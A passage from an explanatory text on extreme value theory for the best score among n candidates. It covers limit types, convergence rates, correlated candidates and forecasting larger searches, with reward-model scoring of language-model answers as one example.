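In a search, ξ determines how the gain from each tenfold increase in candidates changes. For large n, the characteristic value rises about 10^ξ times as much from 10n to 100n candidates as it does from n to 10n. This ratio is 3.16 for Pareto scores with α = 2, 0.1 for uniform scores and 1 for exponential scores. For Gaussian scores it also tends to 1, though it is only 0.87 at n = 1,000.

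### Von Mises's conditions and the norming constants

These conditions can be awkward to check directly. In 1936 Richard von Mises gave simpler ones that are sufficient when the scores have a density f:

- Fréchet: x·f(x)/(1 − F(x)) tends to α as x grows.
- Weibull: (x* − x)·f(x)/(1 − F(x)) tends to β as x approaches the ceiling.
- Gumbel: the slope of (1 − F(x))/f(x) tends to 0 at the top of the range.

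The Fréchet condition works because f/(1 − F) is the rate at which the logarithm of the survival function falls. If this rate is close to α/x, then between x and tx the logarithm falls by about α·log t, so the survival function is multiplied by about t^(−α), as regular variation requires. De Haan (1970), in *On regular variation and its application*, proves a more general version of this step, known as Karamata's theorem.

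If the density f is smooth enough and the slope of (1 − F)/f tends to a number ξ as x approaches the top of its range, the limit is G_ξ. For Pareto scores, this ratio is x/α, so its slope is 1/α. For uniform scores, it is 1 − x, so its slope is −1. The ratio is constant for exponential scores and close to 1/x for Gaussian scores when x is large, so both slopes tend to 0.

Once the type is known, the norming constants come from the characteristic value. Lo's choices are:

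- Fréchet: b_n = 0 and a_n = u(n)
- Weibull: b_n = x* and a_n = x* − u(n)
- Gumbel: b_n = u(n) and a_n = u(en) − u(n), where e is 2.718…

For the Gumbel type, a_n is the gain from making the search 2.7 times as large. Piterbarg and Rodionov instead set a_n to w(u(n)), the auxiliary function at the characteristic value, which is equivalent for large n. The table applies these rules to four standard distributions.

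| Scores | ξ | a_n | b_n | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, lowest score 1 | 1/α | n^(1/α) | 0 | Fréchet with index α |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | −1 | 1/n | 1 | Weibull with β = 1 |
| Exponential with mean μ | 0 | μ | μ log n | Gumbel |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1/√(2 log n) | √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n)) | Gumbel |

Each row follows because (1 − c/n)^n tends to e^(−c). For exponential scores with mean 1, for example, the survival function at x + log n is e^(−x)/n, so the probability that the best of n scores is at most x + log n tends to exp(−e^(−x)).

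The Gaussian row needs the long formula for b_n because, by Lo's result on types, an error in b_n leaves the limit unchanged only if it becomes small compared with a_n. The leading term √(2 log n) is too high by (log log n + log 4π)/2 times a_n, which is 2.2 times a_n at a thousand candidates and 2.6 times at a million. This multiple grows without limit, so with √(2 log n) alone the rescaled best would drift slowly towards minus infinity.

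### The same limit with different growth

The type of the limit describes the shape of the variation around b_n but does not determine how fast b_n grows. This matters most for the Gumbel type (ξ = 0), which includes all the distributions in the next table.

| Scores | u(1,000) | u(1,000,000) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 6.91 | 13.8 | 2.00 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 3.09 | 4.75 | 1.54 |
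| Lognormal, median 1, logarithm with standard deviation 1 | 22.0 | 116 | 5.28 |
| Survival function exp(−1/(1 − x)) for x near its ceiling of 1 | 0.855 | 0.928 | 1.08 |

The Gumbel domain therefore includes light-tailed distributions, some heavy-tailed ones and some bounded ones. *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022) follows the usual convention and calls the Fréchet limit heavy-tailed, the Gumbel limit light-tailed and the Weibull limit bounded. These labels describe the limits well, but scores with a Gumbel limit are not necessarily light-tailed.

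Piterbarg and Rodionov call the domain "extremely broad" and describe a way to subdivide it. One class has tails like exp(−C·x^p), whose characteristic value grows like a power of log n. A heavier class has tails like exp(−C·(log x)^p) with p above 1, and its characteristic value is about

exp(((log n)/C)^(1/p)).

The lognormal distribution belongs to this class, with p = 2. When p is slightly above 1, the growth is close to a power of n over any practical range, but ξ is still 0. The scale continues with still heavier tails, and each class adds another repeated logarithm to the formula for w. Piterbarg and Rodionov mention that these differences matter in insurance, where premiums depend directly on the form of the tail. The limit theorem alone does not determine that form.

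When ξ is positive, the best score grows as n^ξ, up to a slowly varying factor. When ξ is negative, the gap between the best score and the ceiling shrinks as n^ξ, again up to such a factor.

### Scores with no limit

The theorem applies only if the rescaled maximum converges, and *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, a study of atmospheric energy, points out that the theorem does not guarantee this. *Rates of convergence for extremes of geometric random variables* (2015) lists the geometric and Poisson distributions as well-known cases in which the rescaled maximum doesn't converge.

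Suppose each candidate's score is the number of heads a fair coin gives before its first tail. The score has a geometric distribution, and the chance of a score of k or more is 2^(−k). The table shows the chance that the best score equals each value from 8 to 12.

| n | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 12% | 23% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| 1,448 | 6% | 18% | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 12% | 23% | 24% | 17% |

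Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 shifts the distribution up by one and leaves its shape almost unchanged. Halfway between those values on a logarithmic scale, the distribution has a different shape. Both shapes recur with every further doubling, so the distribution never converges to a single shape as n grows.

Other norming constants can't help, because all three limits are continuous. If the rescaled best converged to one of them, the probability of its most likely value would shrink to zero as n grows. But for large n, the most likely best score here always has a probability between 23.6% and 25%.

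The cause is rounding. *On asymptotic behavior of almost surely extreme values of independent random variables* (2025) represents a geometric variable using an exponential one. Our coin-tossing score has the same distribution as an exponential score with mean 1.44, rounded down to a whole number. The best exponential score has a standard deviation of about 1.85 however large the search, so rounding always distorts its distribution noticeably, in a way that depends on where log n falls between the rounding points.

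For Poisson scores the problem is worse. With a mean of 1, the best of 1,000 is 5 with probability 53% and 6 with probability 37%. The best of a million is 8 with probability 32% and 9 with 57%. As n grows, the chance that the best score falls outside two neighbouring values tends to zero. *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes* (2020) contrasts this clustering with the negative binomial distribution, a relative of the geometric, whose best score stays spread over many integers. It credits Anderson with the first rigorous result of this kind. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) points out that, for any sequence of thresholds, the chance that the best Poisson score stays at or below the threshold can converge only to 0 or 1.

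For whole-number scores with no ceiling, the best score has a limit only if the chance of scoring above k, divided by the chance of scoring k or more, tends to 1 as k grows. The coin-tossing score and the Poisson distribution fail this condition, because the ratio is always 1/2 for the first and tends to 0 for the second. Some discrete scores do converge. If the chance of scoring k or more is 1/k², the ratio is 0.98 at k = 100 and tends to 1, and the best score has a Fréchet limit with α = 2.

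If a score has a positive chance of equalling its largest possible value, as a die roll does, the best of n has no non-degenerate limit either, because for large n it almost certainly equals that value.

Strictly speaking, the same is true of Gaussian scores recorded to two decimal places, because the spread of the best score shrinks as n grows and eventually falls below the rounding step. With a standard deviation of 1, that would take more than 10^3,500 candidates. A practical search can ignore the discreteness if the steps between possible scores are small compared with the spread of the best score at the actual n.

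The best score can also lack a limit when scores are continuous, as with the survival function exp(−x − sin x) for positive x. The sine repeats every 2π, so the distribution of the best score returns to the same shape each time n grows by a factor of e^(2π), about 535, but changes shape in between. With the slowly varying survival function 1/log x, the best score M_n varies so widely that (log M_n)/n has a Fréchet limit but M_n itself does not.

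That last example uses a logarithm, so it goes beyond shifting and stretching. Barbe shows that if we allow any increasing transformation, which may depend on n, every non-degenerate distribution can occur as a limit. There are only three types because the theorem allows only linear rescaling. Even so, Barbe proves that no sequence of non-decreasing functions gives the best of n geometric scores a non-degenerate limit.

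Independence matters as well. If all pairs of Gaussian scores have the same positive correlation, their shared component has the same variance for every n. The best score minus a suitable b_n therefore has a Gaussian limit, which is not one of the three.

Weaker dependence can leave the limit unchanged. Piterbarg and Rodionov describe a condition due to Berman for a sequence of Gaussian scores in which scores j places apart have correlation r(j). If r(j)·log j tends to zero, the best score has the same Gumbel limit, with the same norming constants, as for independent scores. Mittal and Ylvisaker showed that if r(j)·log j tends to a positive number instead, the limit is the distribution of a Gumbel variable plus an independent Gaussian one.

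### Comparison with the central limit theorem

MathWorld's *Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko Theorem* calls the theorem the extreme-value counterpart of the central limit theorem, which concerns sums. The sum of many independent draws from one distribution with finite, non-zero variance is approximately Gaussian once we subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. The limits are similarly stable, since the sum of k independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian and the best of k independent draws from a Gumbel distribution is Gumbel.

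The central limit theorem guarantees convergence whenever the variance is finite, and its norming constants require only the mean and variance of one draw. It applies to geometric and Poisson scores. The spread of their sum grows like √n, so steps of one unit soon become negligible. The spread of their best score doesn't grow this way, so the steps remain significant. No condition on the mean and variance guarantees that the maximum converges, and finding its norming constants requires the survival function at very high scores.

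The two theorems also depend on different parts of the distribution. *Extremes and Records* explains that for power-law tails with α above 2, typical values dominate the sum and its limit is Gaussian. The sum has a different limit only when α is below 2, which makes the variance infinite. Sums of scores from Student's t distributions with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom therefore both have a Gaussian limit, while the best scores have Fréchet limits with indices 3 and 5.

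### From Fréchet to de Haan

Mathematicians developed the theorem over more than forty years. In 1927 Maurice Fréchet published a study of the limiting distribution of the largest value, and Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published theirs in 1928. De Haan credits Fréchet with the Fréchet and Weibull types and Fisher and Tippett with the Gumbel type, whereas according to *Tauberian Korevaar*, Fisher and Tippett obtained all three, though they gave no references and only sketched their proofs.

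In 1936 von Mises published the sufficient conditions given above for recognising which limit applies. In a short note of 1941, the Soviet mathematician Boris Gnedenko first stated rigorously that no other types exist. He published the full proof in 1943, in French, in the American journal *Annals of Mathematics*. An English translation appeared only in 1992, along with Smith's *Introduction to Gnedenko (1943) On the Limiting Distribution of the Maximum*.

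Gnedenko also found necessary and sufficient conditions for all three domains. Those for the Fréchet and Weibull types are the regular variation conditions still in use. His condition for the Gumbel type required a suitable auxiliary function to exist but gave no way to find one. De Haan reports that Gnedenko considered this condition neither final in theory nor very satisfactory in practice.

Laurens de Haan made this the main problem of his doctoral research in Amsterdam. Karamata had developed the theory of regular variation in 1930, but it was not enough for the Gumbel domain, where the survival function may fall faster than any power. De Haan extended the theory to cover it, first in *A form of regular variation and its applications* (1969) and then in his thesis of October 1970. His quantile condition needs no auxiliary function and applies to the Gumbel domain in the same way as to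 the other two.

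## Where the three types are a poor guide at realistic n

A Pareto score with α = 3 has a Fréchet limit and a lognormal score has a Gumbel limit, so the best Pareto score must be larger once there are enough candidates, but that can take millions. Suppose the lognormal score has median 1 and its logarithm has standard deviation 1. Its characteristic value is then 22 for a thousand candidates, compared with 10 for the Pareto score, and 116 for a million, compared with 100. The Pareto value becomes larger only at about three million candidates. At a billion, it is 1,000, compared with roughly 400 for the lognormal.

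### Different growth under the same limit

The logarithm of a lognormal score is Gaussian, so its characteristic value is e^z(n), where z(n) is the characteristic value of a Gaussian score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since z(n) grows like √(2 log n),

u(n) ≈ exp(√(2 log n)).

This formula gives 41 for a thousand candidates and 192 for a million, instead of 22 and 116. As shown earlier, √(2 log n) is more than half a standard deviation too high at these sizes, and the formula magnifies that error by using √(2 log n) as an exponent.

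The lognormal's characteristic value u(n) grows faster than any power of log n and slower than any power of n. Its logarithm is about √(2 log n), which for large n is greater than k·log log n, the logarithm of (log n)^k, and less than c·log n, the logarithm of n^c. Over a limited range, though, lognormal growth is hard to tell from a power law. Near a thousand candidates, u(n) grows as fast as the characteristic value of a Pareto score with α = 3.4. The matching α is 4.9 near a million and 6.2 near a billion.

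The survival function exp(−√x) is the heavy-tailed case p = 1/2 of exp(−x^p), so the growth law found earlier for that family becomes

u(n) = (log n)².

Going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies this by four, compared with two for exponential scores. The standard deviation of the best score rises from about 21 to about 39, but as a share of the average best score it falls from 37% to 19%.

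Growth can be much faster than this for tails exp(−(log x)^γ) with γ only slightly above 1. The table includes γ = 1.1, calculated with the exact formula in *Moderately Heavy Extreme Values under Extreme Long Range Dependence* (2025).

| Scores | Limit | u(1,000) | u(1,000,000) | u(1,000,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Gumbel | 3.09 | 4.75 | 6.00 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | Gumbel | 6.91 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
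| Survival function exp(−√x) | Gumbel | 47.7 | 191 | 429 |
| Lognormal, median 1 | Gumbel | 22.0 | 116.0 | 402.5 |
| Survival function exp(−(log x)^1.1) | Gumbel | 329 | 53,200 | 6.8 million |
| Pareto, α = 3 | Fréchet | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

For γ = 1.1, going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies the characteristic value by 162, as it would for a Pareto score with α of about 1.36. The apparent α rises with n, as it must for a score with ξ = 0, but doesn't reach 2 until n is about 10^312.

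The Pareto tail is heavier than the lognormal tail, which is heavier than exp(−√x), but at a thousand candidates their characteristic values are in the reverse order. Changing the units of one score would move the points where the order changes, but not the growth factors. From a thousand candidates to a million, the characteristic value grows by a factor of 10 for the Pareto score, 5.3 for the lognormal and 4 for exp(−√x).

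### Tails heavier than any power law

If the logarithm of a score has a Pareto distribution, the score itself is log-Pareto. Its survival function is (log x)^(−α) for x above e, and its characteristic value is

u(n) = exp(n^(1/α)).

With α = 3 this is 8.6 for ten candidates, 22,000 for a thousand and about 3 × 10^43 for a million. It grows faster than any power of n, and the best score has no limit under linear rescaling. The earlier example with survival function 1/log x is the case α = 1.

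The best score is also far higher than the second best. Their logarithms follow the law for Pareto scores, so with α = 3 the median ratio of the best score's logarithm to the second best's is 1.26. At that ratio, the best is about 13 times as high as the second best if the second best is e^10, and about 200 billion times as high if it is e^100. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes a similar effect for log-Cauchy variables, whose logarithms have a Cauchy distribution: when two draws both exceed a large threshold, one is still typically much larger than the other. The paper suggests calling such distributions "super heavy-tailed".

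The best of n log-Pareto scores can have a limiting distribution if we rescale it by taking a power as well as dividing by a constant, which amounts to rescaling its logarithm linearly. *Distance between exact and approximate distributions of partial maxima under power normalization* (2016) lists six possible types of limit for this rescaling, instead of three. A physical quantity could follow a log-Pareto law only over a limited range, because the law also allows impossible values, such as a seedling yield of 10^43 kg, which is more than the mass of the Milky Way.

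### A mixture that looks Gaussian in a small search

In the examples so far, one formula describes the whole tail. Suppose instead that 99% of candidates come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 and 1% from a Gaussian with standard deviation 3, both with mean 0. The survival function is

0.99·(1 − Φ(x)) + 0.01·(1 − Φ(x/3)).

Setting this equal to 1/n and solving numerically gives the second column of the table.

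| n | u(n), mixture | u(n), standard Gaussian | Share of scores above the mixture's u(n) that come from the wide 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 3% |
| 100 | 2.41 | 2.33 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.92 | 3.09 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.2 | 4.75 | almost 100% |

A search of ten or a hundred candidates gives little sign of what a larger one will find. The standard deviation of the mixture is 1.04, close to the 1 of ordinary candidates. A hundred candidates include none from the wide group 37% of the time, and half of the wide group scores between −2 and 2, where ordinary candidates are common. Only about 9% of searches of a hundred candidates find a score above 4.

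Once nearly all the top scores come from the wide group, u(n) is close to 3·z(n/100), three times the Gaussian value for a search with a hundredth as many candidates. This gives 3.84 at a thousand candidates and 11.2 at a million. The mixture and the standard Gaussian have the same Gumbel limit, so the change can't be predicted from the type.

Reward-model ratings may have a similar structure. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, drew 1,024 answers to each of nine GSM8K problems and plotted the ratings. For each problem, the ratings looked like a mixture of two Gaussians with different means and variances. They report the same two-peaked pattern for all three reward models they used and suspect it arises because the usual training method pushes the ratings of preferred and rejected answers apart.

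To approximate the best rating, Faria and Smith keep only the component with the larger variance and multiply n by that component's share of the answers. That component does supply the top scores when n is large enough, but the n required may be impossibly large. Suppose half the ratings are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and the other half are normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The second group supplies most of the scores above any level up to 12, and only about one candidate in 10^15 scores above 12. At a realistic n, the component with the higher mean can therefore matter more than the one with the larger variance. When the components are correct and incorrect answers, whether the search helps also depends on which one supplies the winner, which is covered in the discussion of proxies.

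### Why Gaussian scores converge slowly

Even when scores are exactly Gaussian, the distribution of the best score approaches the Gumbel distribution slowly as n grows. The derivation of the Gumbel limit makes two approximations, and the slow convergence comes from the second.

The first approximation replaces (1 − p)^n with e^(−np), where p is the chance that one candidate beats a given score. The error is at most 0.27/(n − 1), which is less than 0.0003 for a thousand candidates. This bound follows from an inequality used in the proofs in Zhu and Xiao's *Improved Convergence Rates of Normal Extremes*.

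The second treats the Gaussian tail above u(n) as exponential. At the score u + t/u, where u stands for u(n), the exponent in the Gaussian density is

(u + t/u)²/2 = u²/2 + t + t²/(2u²).

The Gumbel approximation keeps t and drops the last term. Since u² is close to 2 log n, the dropped term is about t²/(4 log n), so halving it requires squaring the number of candidates, for instance from a thousand to a million.

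Fisher and Tippett noted in 1928 that Gaussian maxima approach their limit with "extreme slowness". In 1979, Peter Hall quantified this using the largest difference, over all scores, between the true probability that the rescaled best stays below a score and the Gumbel probability. As Gasull and colleagues recount, he proved that this difference lies between two constant multiples of 1/log n, and that no other norming constants improve the rate. His upper bound, 3/log n, is uninformative for n up to 20 because it exceeds 1.

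The rate describes how fast the error shrinks, but the error may be small to begin with. Gasull and colleagues computed the error for several choices of constants. Their own choice is b_n = u(n) and a_n = u(n)/(1 + u(n)²).

| Norming constants | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 10^10 | n = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's | 0.154 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Gasull and colleagues' | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

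With the better constants, no probability is off by more than about two percentage points even for ten candidates. At n = 1,000, switching to them reduces the error as much as raising n to ten billion would. Faria and Smith compared the Gumbel distribution with 10,000 simulated searches and also found a close fit from about n = 32. They drew the scores from a Gaussian distribution, so their result is not evidence about the ratings of real answers.

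A small absolute error in probability can still be a large proportional error in the upper tail. The chance that the best of a thousand Gaussian scores exceeds 5 is 0.029%. The Gumbel approximation with b_n = u(n), and with a_n equal to the survival function divided by the density at u(n), gives 0.16%, more than five times too high. Zhu and Xiao show that faster overall convergence may not improve accuracy there. The usual formulas for the constants give convergence at the rate (log log n)²/log n, which is slower than with Hall's constants. Yet in simulations with the squared maximum, the corresponding simple constants are more accurate in the upper tail, even at n = 100,000.

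The asymptotic error formulas can themselves be inaccurate. Lei and colleagues measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. With the usual constants, they find that this error approaches (log log n)²/(16 log n), which is 0.034 at n = 1,000. The true distance there is at least 0.11, because the average of the rescaled best score is 0.11 below its limit, Euler's constant.

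Changing the scale of the score can speed up convergence. Squaring a Gaussian score turns the x² in the exponent into a linear term, so the tail is much closer to an exponential. Hall showed in 1980 that the squared maximum can converge at the rate 1/(log n)², and Zhu and Xiao apply a further transformation to reach 1/(log n)³. After their transformation, the distribution of the maximum is almost identical to the Gumbel at n = 200. The approximating distribution can also change with n. *On accompanying measures and asymptotic expansions in limit theorems for maximum* (2020) constructs a sequence of such distributions for scores of Gumbel type and proves that convergence is much faster than the logarithmic rate of the fixed Gumbel limit.

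### The shape parameter at finite n

In a search of n candidates, the slope of (1 − F)/f at u(n) describes the tail better than the slope's limit, ξ, does. This slope is called the effective shape, ξ_n.

For Gaussian scores (1 − F)/f is close to 1/x, so its slope is close to −1/x² and

ξ_n ≈ −1/(2 log n).

This is negative for every finite n, so a Weibull-type distribution fits the best Gaussian score better than the Gumbel does. Fisher and Tippett observed this in 1928. Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2019), in *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model*, explain that replacing 0 with ξ_n reduces the error from order 1/log n to order 1/(log n)². The next table compares the two approximations for a thousand candidates, with the same a_n and b_n as in the example above.

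| Chance that the best of 1,000 Gaussian scores exceeds | Exact | Gumbel, ξ = 0 | Weibull type, ξ = −0.082 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 20.8% | 22.2% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.029% | 0.16% | 0.011% |

The Weibull-type approximation is closer at all three scores, but it has a ceiling at 6.7 that Gaussian scores don't have. At a million candidates the ceiling is 9.9. A negative fitted shape therefore doesn't prove that the scores are bounded.

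The effective shape also shows why Gumbel-type scores can behave so differently. It tends to zero in every row of the next table.

| Scores | ξ_n at n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival function exp(−√x) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Lognormal, logarithm with standard deviation 1 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
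| Survival function exp(−(log x)^1.1) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

At realistic n, the best Gaussian score looks slightly bounded and the best lognormal score looks like a power law. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) points out that a shape parameter fitted to data tends to be closer to its finite-n value than to its limit. A researcher who fits ξ = 0.2 to lognormal maxima may have described the data correctly, even though the limit is zero.

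The effective shape usually changes slowly, so it is useful for modest extrapolation. The mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians is an exception. Its effective shape is −0.25 at ten candidates, 0.03 at a hundred, 0.71 at a thousand and −0.06 at a million. The value at a thousand is so high because the wide group is just starting to dominate the tail there. If we assumed the shape stayed at 0.71 from a thousand candidates upwards, we would predict a characteristic value of about 260 at a million, but the true value is 11.2.

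Real measurements raise the same problem. *How long should a block be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) studies how many observations to group before fitting the three-type formula to each group's maximum. One of its data sets contains 921 daily maximum wind gusts from a Californian weather station, the highest being 92 miles per hour. When fitted to single days, the formula implied 50-year maxima far above that record. Fits to the maxima of longer periods roughly agreed with one another and implied more moderate extremes. Part of any such difference may be estimation error, and this matters when forecasting a larger search.

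### Correlated candidates

We can express the factor √(1 − ρ), by which an equal correlation ρ lowers the average best Gaussian score, as a smaller number of candidates. To leading order,

√(1 − ρ)·√(2 log n) = √(2 log(n^(1−ρ))),

so n correlated candidates are worth about n^(1−ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the formula reduces a thousand candidates to 32 and a million to 1,000. Matching the exact averages gives about 56 and 2,000, so the loss is smaller than the formula suggests but still enormous.

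Equal correlation is an extreme case, because every candidate shares something with every other. In many sequences, only candidates that are close together resemble each other. For example, Faria and Smith's method for sampling answers cuts the current answer at a random point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result, so successive answers often begin with the same words. Keeping the highest-scoring answer from n steps of such a chain would gain less than keeping the highest-scoring of n independent draws from the same distribution.

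When dependence fades fast enough with distance, its effect is often to replace n by nθ, as in the random walk through a social network. Statisticians call θ the extremal index. Belzile and Davison give the general result, which in the notation used here is

P(M_n ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ)

for large n and high x.

For example, take independent numbers Z_1, Z_2, ..., and let candidate i's score be the larger of Z_i and Z_(i+1). The best of n candidates is then the largest of n + 1 Z's. But a single score is about twice as likely as a single Z to exceed a high level, so the best of n independent scores would be about as high as the largest of 2n Z's. Hence θ = 1/2. High scores come in pairs because each high Z gives two neighbouring candidates a high score. In general, 1/θ is the average size of a cluster of high scores.

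How much clustering lowers the best score depends on the tail. With an extremal index θ of 1/2, the characteristic value of exponential scores falls by 0.69 times their mean, whatever n is. For Pareto scores with α = 2, it falls by 29%. For Gaussian scores, it falls by 0.21 standard deviations at a thousand candidates and 0.14 at a million. For uniform scores, the gap to the upper bound doubles. In each case the best score grows at the same rate as under independence, whereas equal correlation between Gaussian scores reduces the multiplier of √(2 log n). The extremal index can't describe equal correlation, because that dependence doesn't fade with distance.

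The limit can also mislead when candidates are correlated. For Gaussian sequences that satisfy Berman's condition, θ is 1 even if neighbouring candidates have a correlation of 0.9, so the limit is the same as if these near-duplicates were independent. *The Extremes of a Triangular Array of Normal Random Variables* (Hsing, Hüsler and Reiss, 1996) shows that high scores still cluster in the limit if the correlation ρ between neighbours rises towards 1 as n grows, with (1 − ρ)·log n converging to a positive number. For a fixed correlation, this suggests that clustering matters unless (1 − ρ)·log n is large. With ρ = 0.9, this product is only 0.7 at a thousand candidates and 1.4 at a million.

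Suppose a thousand candidates consist of 500 independent pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair. If one member of a pair scores above u(1,000), the other has a 44% chance of doing so too. At that level, the thousand candidates are equivalent to about 780 independent ones. For a million candidates in such pairs, the chance is still 26%, although it tends to zero as n grows.

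## Forecasting the best of a larger search from a smaller sample

Suppose a language model has written 5,000 answers to a prompt, a reward model has scored them, and we want to predict the highest score among a million answers. In general, we have m independent scores from one distribution and want to predict the highest of N scores, where N is much larger than m.

If N were smaller than m, we could forecast the best of N from the sample alone, by averaging the best score over every group of N scores in it. With the m scores in ascending order, the ith is the best of a random group with probability C(i − 1, N − 1)/C(m, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This average needs no assumption about the tail, but it works only up to N = m. Drawing from the sample with replacement doesn't help for larger N, because the result can never exceed the sample's highest score.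 The characteristic value for a million candidates lies above all 5,000 scores 99.5% of the time, so we need a formula for the part of the tail beyond the sample.

### Why the bulk of the scores says little

One option is to fit a single distribution to all the scores and read off u(N). The fit mostly describes ordinary scores, because there are far more of them. But the best of a million depends almost entirely on the upper tail. The t distributions and the Gaussian mixture discussed earlier can both look like a single Gaussian in a small sample and still give much higher scores in a large search.

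*A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (2018) describes extreme value statistics as "the art of extrapolation". The method takes the form of the tail from limit theorems and estimates the tail's parameters from only the high scores.

### Block maxima

The older method fits the three-type formula directly to a set of maxima.

1. Divide the m scores into blocks of r and keep the best score of each block.
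2. Fit the distribution exp(−(1 + ξ(x − b)/a)^(−1/ξ)) to these block maxima, which gives a location b, a scale a and a shape ξ.
3. A search of N candidates contains N/r blocks, so raise the fitted distribution to the power N/r.

By max-stability, the result has the same shape ξ, and its location is

b + a·((N/r)^ξ − 1)/ξ,

or b + a·log(N/r) when ξ = 0. With 10,000 scores in blocks of 100 and a target of a million, N/r is 10,000. The location is then b + 9.2a for ξ = 0 and b + 15.1a for ξ = 0.1.

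The best of r scores follows the three-type formula only approximately. *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (2013) notes that users generally take the fit for granted and that this can bias the results. Larger blocks reduce the bias but leave fewer maxima to fit. The method also wastes data. If we divide 10,000 scores into blocks of 100, we lose on average 36 of the top 100 scores because each shares a block with a higher one.

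Sometimes the forecast has to be made from maxima because only the maxima were kept. River records may contain only the highest level of each year, and a search program may log only the best of each batch of 16 answers.

### Scores above a threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every score above some high threshold t. It relies on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan published in 1974 and James Pickands in 1975. Suppose the rescaled best of n has a limit with shape ξ. Then there is a positive scale σ_t, which depends on the threshold, such that for every positive x

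P((X − t)/σ_t > x | X > t) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)

as t approaches the top of the range. When ξ = 0 the right-hand side is e^(−x), and when 1 + ξx is negative it is 0. The converse also holds, so this theorem covers the same distributions as the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem.

One theorem follows quickly from the other. If F(a_n x + b_n)^n tends to G_ξ(x), then n times the survival function at a_n x + b_n tends to −log G_ξ(x) = (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ), which equals 1 at x = 0. Dividing the survival function at a_n x + b_n by its value at b_n therefore gives the conditional probability above, with t = b_n and σ_t = a_n.

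The limit is the generalized Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail when ξ is positive, an exponential tail when ξ is 0, and a ceiling at t − σ/ξ when ξ is negative. We can use it to forecast as follows.

1. Choose a threshold t that k of the m scores exceed, and let q = k/m.
2. Subtract t from those k scores, and find the σ and ξ that make the resulting excesses most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation.
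3. Multiply the fitted survival function by q, set it equal to 1/N and solve for the score:

u(N) ≈ t + σ·((qN)^ξ − 1)/ξ,

or t + σ·log(qN) when ξ = 0. Here qN is the number of candidates in the larger search that we expect to exceed t.

The theorem doesn't specify how high t must be. With too high a threshold, few scores remain and the estimates are noisy. With too low a threshold, ordinary scores distort the fit. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures for choosing it. Several of them use the fact that, if the generalized Pareto formula holds above t, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − t). For ξ below 1, the average excess over v is therefore

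(σ + ξ(v − t))/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v. An analyst can plot the average excess against the threshold and look for the point where the line becomes straight, or refit the model at several thresholds and see where the estimate of ξ settles.

Belzile and Davison advise keeping a smaller percentage of scores as the sample grows, though the fit needs at least 20 or so excesses. Their example uses 3,311 daily rainfall totals above 2 mm from summers in Padova between 1878 and 2016. The maximum likelihood estimate of ξ varies considerably with the threshold, but the estimated 100-year rainfall hardly changes. Errors in ξ and σ tend to offset each other, so the forecast can be steadier than either parameter.

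### An extrapolation to a million candidates

Suppose the top 10% of scores lie above t and σ = 1. For a search of a million candidates, qN is 100,000. The table shows how far the characteristic value exceeds t for three values of ξ.

| N | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8 | 11.5 | 21.6 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 8.4 | 18.4 | 53.1 |

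The highest forecast is about 1.6 times the lowest at a thousand candidates, more than three times at a million, and more than six times at a billion. The excess over t is slightly larger for the average best of a million, at 7.0, 12.1 or 23.8.

A sample of 1,000 scores may not be enough to tell these values of ξ apart. Belzile and Davison give the large-sample variance of the maximum likelihood estimate as (1 + ξ)²/k for k excesses, so the standard error is 1/√k if the true ξ is 0. With 1,000 scores and a top-10% threshold, k is 100 and the standard error is 0.1, so an estimate of 0 leaves the values of ξ in all three columns plausible.

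With 400 excesses, or 4,000 scores, a difference of 0.1 in ξ equals two standard errors. Even then, a test at the usual 5% level would miss a true ξ of 0.1 about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 830 excesses, or 8,300 scores. Separating 0 from 0.01 would take a hundred times as many.

A sample large enough to reject a wrong ξ may still give a rough forecast. With 400 excesses and a true ξ of 0, the forecast excess for a million candidates is 11.5, with a standard error of about 2.8, including the error in σ. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about 31,000 scores.

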